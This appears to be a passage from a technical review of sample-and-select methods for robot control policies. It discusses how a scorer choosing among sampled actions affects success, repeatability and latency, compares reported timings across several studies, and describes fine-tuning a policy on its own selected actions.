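A higher success rate can make outcomes from the same start either more or less consistent. If every start has the same chance of success p, the probability that one of two runs from the same start succeeds and the other fails is 2p(1 − p). Raising success from 24% to 44%, as V-GPS did, would raise that probability from 36% to 49%, while raising success from 83.2% to 90.4% would lower it from 28% to 17%.

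The robot's motion should become more repeatable if the scorer consistently rates one option higher. Suppose the policy goes left or right equally often and the scorer always rates left higher. If the robot executes the highest-scoring sample, it goes left 75% of the time with two samples and 99.6% of the time with eight. A scorer that rates both routes equally leaves the split at 50/50. V-GPS can also choose randomly, with higher-scoring actions more likely, which restores some of the variation.

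A tester could measure the effect by running the policy ten times from each start with new noise, first with single samples and then with selection, and comparing the paths and outcomes.

### Computation and delay

A graphics processor can draw many samples at once, so the delay usually grows much more slowly than the number of samples. The times below come from different machines and policies, so only times in the same row can be compared fairly.

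| Source | Samples per decision | Time without the method | Time with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosasco and colleagues | 100 | 77 ms | 93 ms |
| Nakamoto and colleagues | 50 | 75 ms | 120 ms |
| Kwok and colleagues | 5, then 16 from a Gaussian | 130 ms | about 650 ms |
| Hsieh and colleagues, small scorer | 2 | 681 ms, including the simulator | 718 ms |
| Hsieh and colleagues, GPT-6 as scorer | 2 | 681 ms, including the simulator | 7,403 ms |

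KDPE took 13 milliseconds to draw the other 99 trajectories and 3 milliseconds to estimate their density. On a robot running at 50 actions per second, the total of 16 milliseconds is less than one control step. RoboMonkey's extra half second would last 26 steps, and GPT-6's extra 6.7 seconds would last 336, far longer than a typical chunk. GPT-6's average success rate was no higher than the small scorer's.

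Drawing several samples from a large policy takes much longer without batching. Kwok and colleagues found that 16 OpenVLA samples took 2.4 seconds with the standard program and 0.72 seconds with one that processed them together.

Hiratsuka and colleagues avoid the continuing computation by training the policy on its own selected actions. After ten practice episodes per task, they fine-tuned the policy on the weighted averages from the successful episodes. Using a single sample and no scorer, the partly trained policy then succeeded 70.6% of the time, up from 54.1%. Performance fell on 5 of the 40 tasks, and the method has no check that would restore the old policy when that happens.
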